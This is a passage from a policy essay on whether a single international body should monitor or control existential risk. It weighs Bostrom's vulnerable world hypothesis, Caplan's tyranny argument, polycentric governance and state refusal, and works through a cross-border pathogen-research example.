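Ord thinks support for such an institution may grow over years or decades as people face up to the threats, or come suddenly. States founded the UN after the Second World War, and Ord writes that after new crises, institutions for existential security "may move quickly from unthinkable to inevitable". The Global Priorities Project observed that international action often depends on a shared trauma, and warned that for existential risk such an event "might well come too late".

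This claim has some historical support. The League of Nations followed the First World War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that August they signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests.

The aftermath of Covid-19 is the best recent evidence against it. The pandemic affected every country and gave governments strong reason to prepare better for the next one. Yet they still can't sign the pandemic agreement they adopted, and they turned down the Emergency Platform, which was far more modest than Ord's proposal.

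One difference may be that the Second World War left a few victorious powers that could design the new institution and largely impose it, whereas Covid-19 left governments blaming each other. After a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors might insist on disarmament, but they might also trust each other less than ever and have no functioning governments to negotiate with.

Crises also tend to produce institutions for the hazard that has just struck. Chernobyl led to a convention on nuclear accidents, not on dangerous technologies in general. An engineered pandemic that killed 50 million people would probably lead to strict controls on laboratories, but not to new measures against the risks from volcanoes or AI. A general institution would follow only if people saw the disaster as one example of a wider problem.

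States don't always need a crisis before they act. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, before it had caused any disaster, and states agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. It helped that few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes were on the way. Exercises sometimes have part of the effect of a crisis. The Global Priorities Project reports that the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American in 2002, partly because an exercise had shown how badly prepared the country was. But between the exercise and the purchase, terrorists attacked New York and Washington and someone posted anthrax to senators and journalists, so the exercise probably wasn't enough by itself.

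Waiting is dangerous in any case. If the total risk is 1 in 6 per century, as Ord estimates, and stays constant, the chance of an existential catastrophe during a 30-year wait is about 5%. A smaller catastrophe would not always come first.

If a crisis creates an opening, governments will need a draft agreement ready. American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials worked out the main features of the UN during the war, at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944. When delegates from 50 countries met in San Francisco the following April, they already had a draft to discuss, and they finished the Charter in two months. No government has prepared a comparable draft for existential risk.

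## Should one body hold this responsibility?

The drafters of such an agreement would have to decide whether to give the task to one body or divide it among several. Critics of a single body mostly object to the power it might have, but most of the arguments for one hold even if it has very little power.

### Four reasons for a single body

Existential risks can make each other worse. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, uses solar geoengineering as an example. If a nuclear war or a large eruption stopped the spraying of reflective particles for long, the planet would warm while the survivors were still coping with the first disaster. Somebody has to study nuclear war and geoengineering together, because an expert who considered only one would underestimate its danger.

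Money is also limited. Suppose $100 million spent on one hazard lowers the chance that everyone dies by one in 10 million, and the same sum spent on another lowers it by one in a million. The first saves 820 lives in expectation and the second 8,200. Two agencies with separate budgets might never notice the difference, because each could show that its own spending did some good. There is no world budget to shift between hazards, but national parliaments could use the comparison.

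Some dangers are no agency's responsibility because nobody has thought of them yet, or because the people who have thought of them are also creating them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom recounts two cases in which American nuclear scientists assessed the danger of bombs they were building. In 1942 Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test proved them right. Before a test in 1954, scientists calculated that a new bomb would explode with a force of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual force was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

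Finally, someone has to be responsible for the total risk, which can be high even if every agency keeps the risk from its own hazard low. This reason comes closest to requiring a single body, because if several bodies shared the responsibility, each could blame the others.

A small office could compare hazards, look for new ones and report the total risk without having authority over anyone. But without that authority, it could be held responsible only for the accuracy of its estimate, not for how large the risk is.

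### Why it might need power

Bostrom makes the best-known argument for much stronger institutions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The secret would have leaked eventually, and a handful of people in each country could then have destroyed its cities.

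Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake.
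- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. This is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe.

Changing human motives enough seems hopeless, so Bostrom concentrates on the other two features. A government could guard against dangerous individuals by making everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, and software could alert officials to suspicious activity. He calculates that this would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. Guarding against states would require an institution that could make every country comply.

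Critics often treat this as a recommendation. *Democratising Risk* calls surveillance and policing Bostrom's "preferred solution", but he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the benefits of such powers outweigh the dangers. A reader made a similar correction in a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that criticises him. His argument also does not require a single body, since a very robust system of cooperation between states would count as effective global governance.

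### A tyranny with no outside

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that an authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe might itself become one. He bases this argument on how totalitarian regimes have ended.

Caplan argues that the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course after Stalin and Mao died because their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems had become unworkable. Both regimes were very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. An important reason for the change was that senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea has, but then it fell behind its rivals.

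A totalitarian world government could stagnate safely for a very long time, because its citizens would have no freer country to envy and it would have no rival to fall behind. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* points out that citizens also could not "vote with their feet", since there would be no other country to move to.

Caplan doesn't expect anyone to create such a government on purpose. He thinks a world environmental agency with enough power to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, and might gradually become a political union. In Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. He admitted that this involved guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

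A 5% risk of permanent tyranny spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5% per century, far below Ord's 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. But whether to create a powerful authority depends on how much it would add to the risk of tyranny. Suppose it halved Ord's figure to about 8%. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the authority would be worth creating only if its chance of becoming one was below about 9% per century. Nobody has good enough evidence to say whether that chance would be 1% or 20%.

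Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and that the danger was what it might become later. Bostrom also pointed out that a country with a breakthrough in a technology such as AI could use it to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. But if AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months might be decisive, so a lack of global authority could also end in tyranny.

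Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. He doubts that humanity is doomed without it, because few past problems turned out to be as intolerable as people thought at the time. That is a good reason to doubt most alarms, but it is weaker evidence about extinction risks, because people can only look back on the problems they survived.

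### Who decides what counts as a danger

Even a body with good intentions would have to choose which futures to protect. Ord suggests that humanity should first reach existential security and then take time to reflect on what it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is. For example, a permanent halt to technological progress would be a catastrophe on some views and the safest course on others.

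They use AI as an example. Ord rates it as the largest existential risk, yet by their account *The Precipice* recommends research on making advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping its development. Others who accepted his estimate might have preferred a moratorium. The choice depends on how much people value what AI could bring as well as on the size of the risk.

Fear of extinction could also help governments take powers they would later keep. Cremer and Kemp point to the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, even after the researchers controlled for the disaster's size and severity. The correlation is suggestive, but governments may also use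 more of these powers when a response is already going badly.

Cremer and Kemp want work on the subject to continue. They accept that most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction, and propose that assemblies of ordinary citizens debate the policies. Someone would have to prepare the evidence for these assemblies, so the proposal is more a condition on how a responsible body should work than an argument against having one.

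That condition would be hard to meet, though. If organisers chose 100 people by lot worldwide, about 18 would be Indian, 17 Chinese and 4 American. The United States would be very unlikely to let this group decide its AI policy, but it might let the group tell an international office which questions to study.

### When many centres work better

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric systems, in which many independent bodies make decisions. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police services in 80 American metropolitan areas. They found no large centralised force that did better across several measures than smaller forces in similar neighbourhoods. But areas were more efficient when only a few agencies provided shared services such as crime laboratories.

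In 2009 Ostrom applied the same approach to climate change, arguing that cities, companies and countries need not wait for a perfect global treaty because they can experiment, copy what works and build trust. Julia Kreienkamp and Tom Pegram extended this argument to global catastrophic risks in *Governing Complexity* (2021). They favour institutions that can learn and adapt over ones with fixed mandates and central control, because these risks arise from systems that nobody fully understands.

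Having many centres is an advantage when people are looking for dangers or inventing remedies. Three separate computing centres tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4, and each could have caught another's mistake. The regime complexes that govern climate change and other hazards have some of this advantage.

Dividing responsibility among many bodies becomes a weakness when one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each of 190 countries independently had a 0.1% chance per year of letting a civilisation-ending pathogen escape. The chance of at least one escape would be about 17% per year. Countries also couldn't learn from each other's mistakes, because the first such mistake would end civilisation. Ostrom's police study suggests a mixture, in which many bodies do the daily work and share a few services.

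### States that refuse

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, calls proposals for a global AI regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work" in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He argues that countries will not give up abilities that their rivals are developing, and that software is much harder to control than uranium.

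One of Thierer's examples is the 1997 treaty banning landmines. Despite a worldwide campaign, more than 30 countries refused to sign, including the United States, China, Russia and India. The example has become stronger since he wrote, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. Thierer prefers constant communication between governments and developers, along with informal rules and professional norms, which are easier to agree on than treaties but also easier to ignore.

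*What if states don't listen?*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the same problem but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It gives four reasons why a government might not reduce existential risk: it doesn't know how, can't afford to, has too little incentive, or refuses. Research, money and persuasion can help with the first three. When a government refuses outright, the post argues, many plans are unworkable without some limit on state sovereignty.

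The post cites the World Trade Organization as evidence that powerful countries can accept such limits. The United States had lost nearly half of its cases there and China a third, but both generally respected the rulings. Since 2019, however, the United States has kept the organisation's appeals body from working by blocking new judges. Powerful countries seem to obey an international court only as long as they think the system benefits them.

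Refusal is not always final either. The post also describes how Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with foreign laboratories, although the disease had killed 81% of the 116 people known to have caught it there. Indonesian officials objected that foreign companies would use the samples to make vaccines Indonesia could not afford. A fairer bargain solved much of what had looked like a conflict over sovereignty. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a system in which countries share flu samples and companies contribute money, vaccines and medicines.

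### False comfort and a vague category

The Global Priorities Project worried that other agencies might relax once a UN office for existential risk existed. Something similar happened with pandemics. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, published by American and British experts, ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries. President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference in February 2020. Both countries then had some of the highest COVID-19 death tolls among rich countries.

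Bostrom makes the related point that assessing a risk reduces it only if the assessment leads to some other measure. The best safeguard is probably to let existing agencies keep all their present duties and require them to reply publicly to whatever the new body tells them. They could still reply badly, but they could not claim that the problem was someone else's responsibility.

Another objection is that "existential risk" is too vague for anyone to be made responsible for it. Cremer and Kemp ask how much of its potential humanity would have to lose for a risk to count as existential, and how sure we would have to be that the loss was permanent. Thierer complains that people now call even social media an existential threat. The dangers also have little in common. An expert on asteroids has no special knowledge of viruses, and it would make little sense to put one manager in charge of both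 telescopes and vaccines.

But the dangers share consequences, such as failed harvests and broken supply chains, and somebody can plan for those without being an expert on every cause. Cremer and Kemp themselves think it is naive to ask whether climate change "is" an existential risk. They would rather ask how much it adds to the overall chance of extinction, including through its effects on other dangers. A body that looked only at climate change could not answer that question.

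### A 1% risk across the border

Suppose a country of 50 million people starts making bird flu viruses more contagious to design vaccines in advance. Its scientists put the chance that the programme causes a global catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. Scientists in neighbouring countries put it at 1 in 100.

If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, the neighbours' estimate implies 8.2 million expected deaths, only 50,000 of them in the country itself. The country's own estimate implies just 500 expected deaths at home. Its government could easily believe that the vaccines would save more than 500 of its people. It might also fear that a rival was already running the same programme. Bostrom imagines a similar case, in which scientists on the American bomb project had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten years to rule it out. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear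 that Hitler would get the bomb first.

A single authority with the power to compel would send inspectors and order a halt if a programme's risk exceeded its limit. If the limit were 1% and every programme it stopped carried just that risk, 99 out of 100 would have done no harm. The halt could still be right, because the other one would kill 820 million people. But if a country refused to stop, the authority would need sanctions or force, and bombing the laboratory might release the virus. If the country had nuclear weapons, the authority would probably back down.

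A coordinating body could bring the two groups of scientists together to find out where they disagreed. The neighbours might think there was a 10% chance of a leak and a 10% chance that a leak would cause a catastrophe, or 1% overall. The country's scientists might put both figures at 1%, or 1 in 10,000 overall. Records of accidents at similar laboratories could narrow the disagreement about leaks. The body could then suggest a safer building or a weakened virus, and ask the neighbours to help pay in return for a share of the vaccines. If the country still refused, the body could only publish what it knew.

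In a network of separate bodies, WHO could advise on laboratory safety, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention could ask whether the work was really defensive. Foreign funders could withdraw their money, and suppliers could refuse to sell equipment. Some of this would happen quickly because nobody would need permission from a central office. But each body would see only its own part of the problem, and no one would produce an estimate that both sides trusted.

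The neighbours might then act alone. Thierer discusses Stuxnet, a computer virus that the United States and Israel probably used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, and expects countries to deal with some AI threats the same way. The neighbour with the most alarming estimate would be the most likely to attack, even if its estimate was wrong.

The coordinating body seems best in this case as long as the country is willing to bargain. If it isn't, only an authority with real power could reliably stop the programme, and such an authority is hardest to create in this case.

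### Monitoring without command

Much of the dispute would be easier to resolve if one body were responsible for monitoring the total risk and the power to compel action stayed elsewhere. The table gives a judgement of how serious each objection is for monitoring and for compelling action.

| Objection | Against monitoring and reporting | Against the authority to compel |
|---|---|---|
| It could become a lasting tyranny | Weak, unless it watches individuals | Strong |
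| It would impose some people's values | Moderate, because it chooses what to study | Strong |
| Many centres work better | Weak, because others can publish rival estimates | Moderate; weaker where one failure is enough |
| States will refuse | Moderate, because they can deny access | Strong |
| Others will stop worrying | Strong | Moderate |
| The category is too vague | Weak, because a report can use several definitions | Strong, because an order needs a clear legal limit |

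The objections about tyranny and vagueness apply mainly to compulsion, though no objection applies to it alone. Monitoring can also be dangerous. Bostrom's wearable cameras, for example, would give a government enormous power over its citizens. A body that inspected state programmes and large laboratories would be much less threatening, though it would still need governments to let it in.

Air safety in the United States already works this way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to make them. The Department of Transportation must reply to its recommendations within 90 days, and agencies and companies have adopted roughly four-fifths of them. Congress made the board fully independent of the department in 1975 so that it could criticise the officials who write the rules. Crashes happen often enough to show when the board's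 warnings were right, which gives it a great advantage over any monitor of existential risk.
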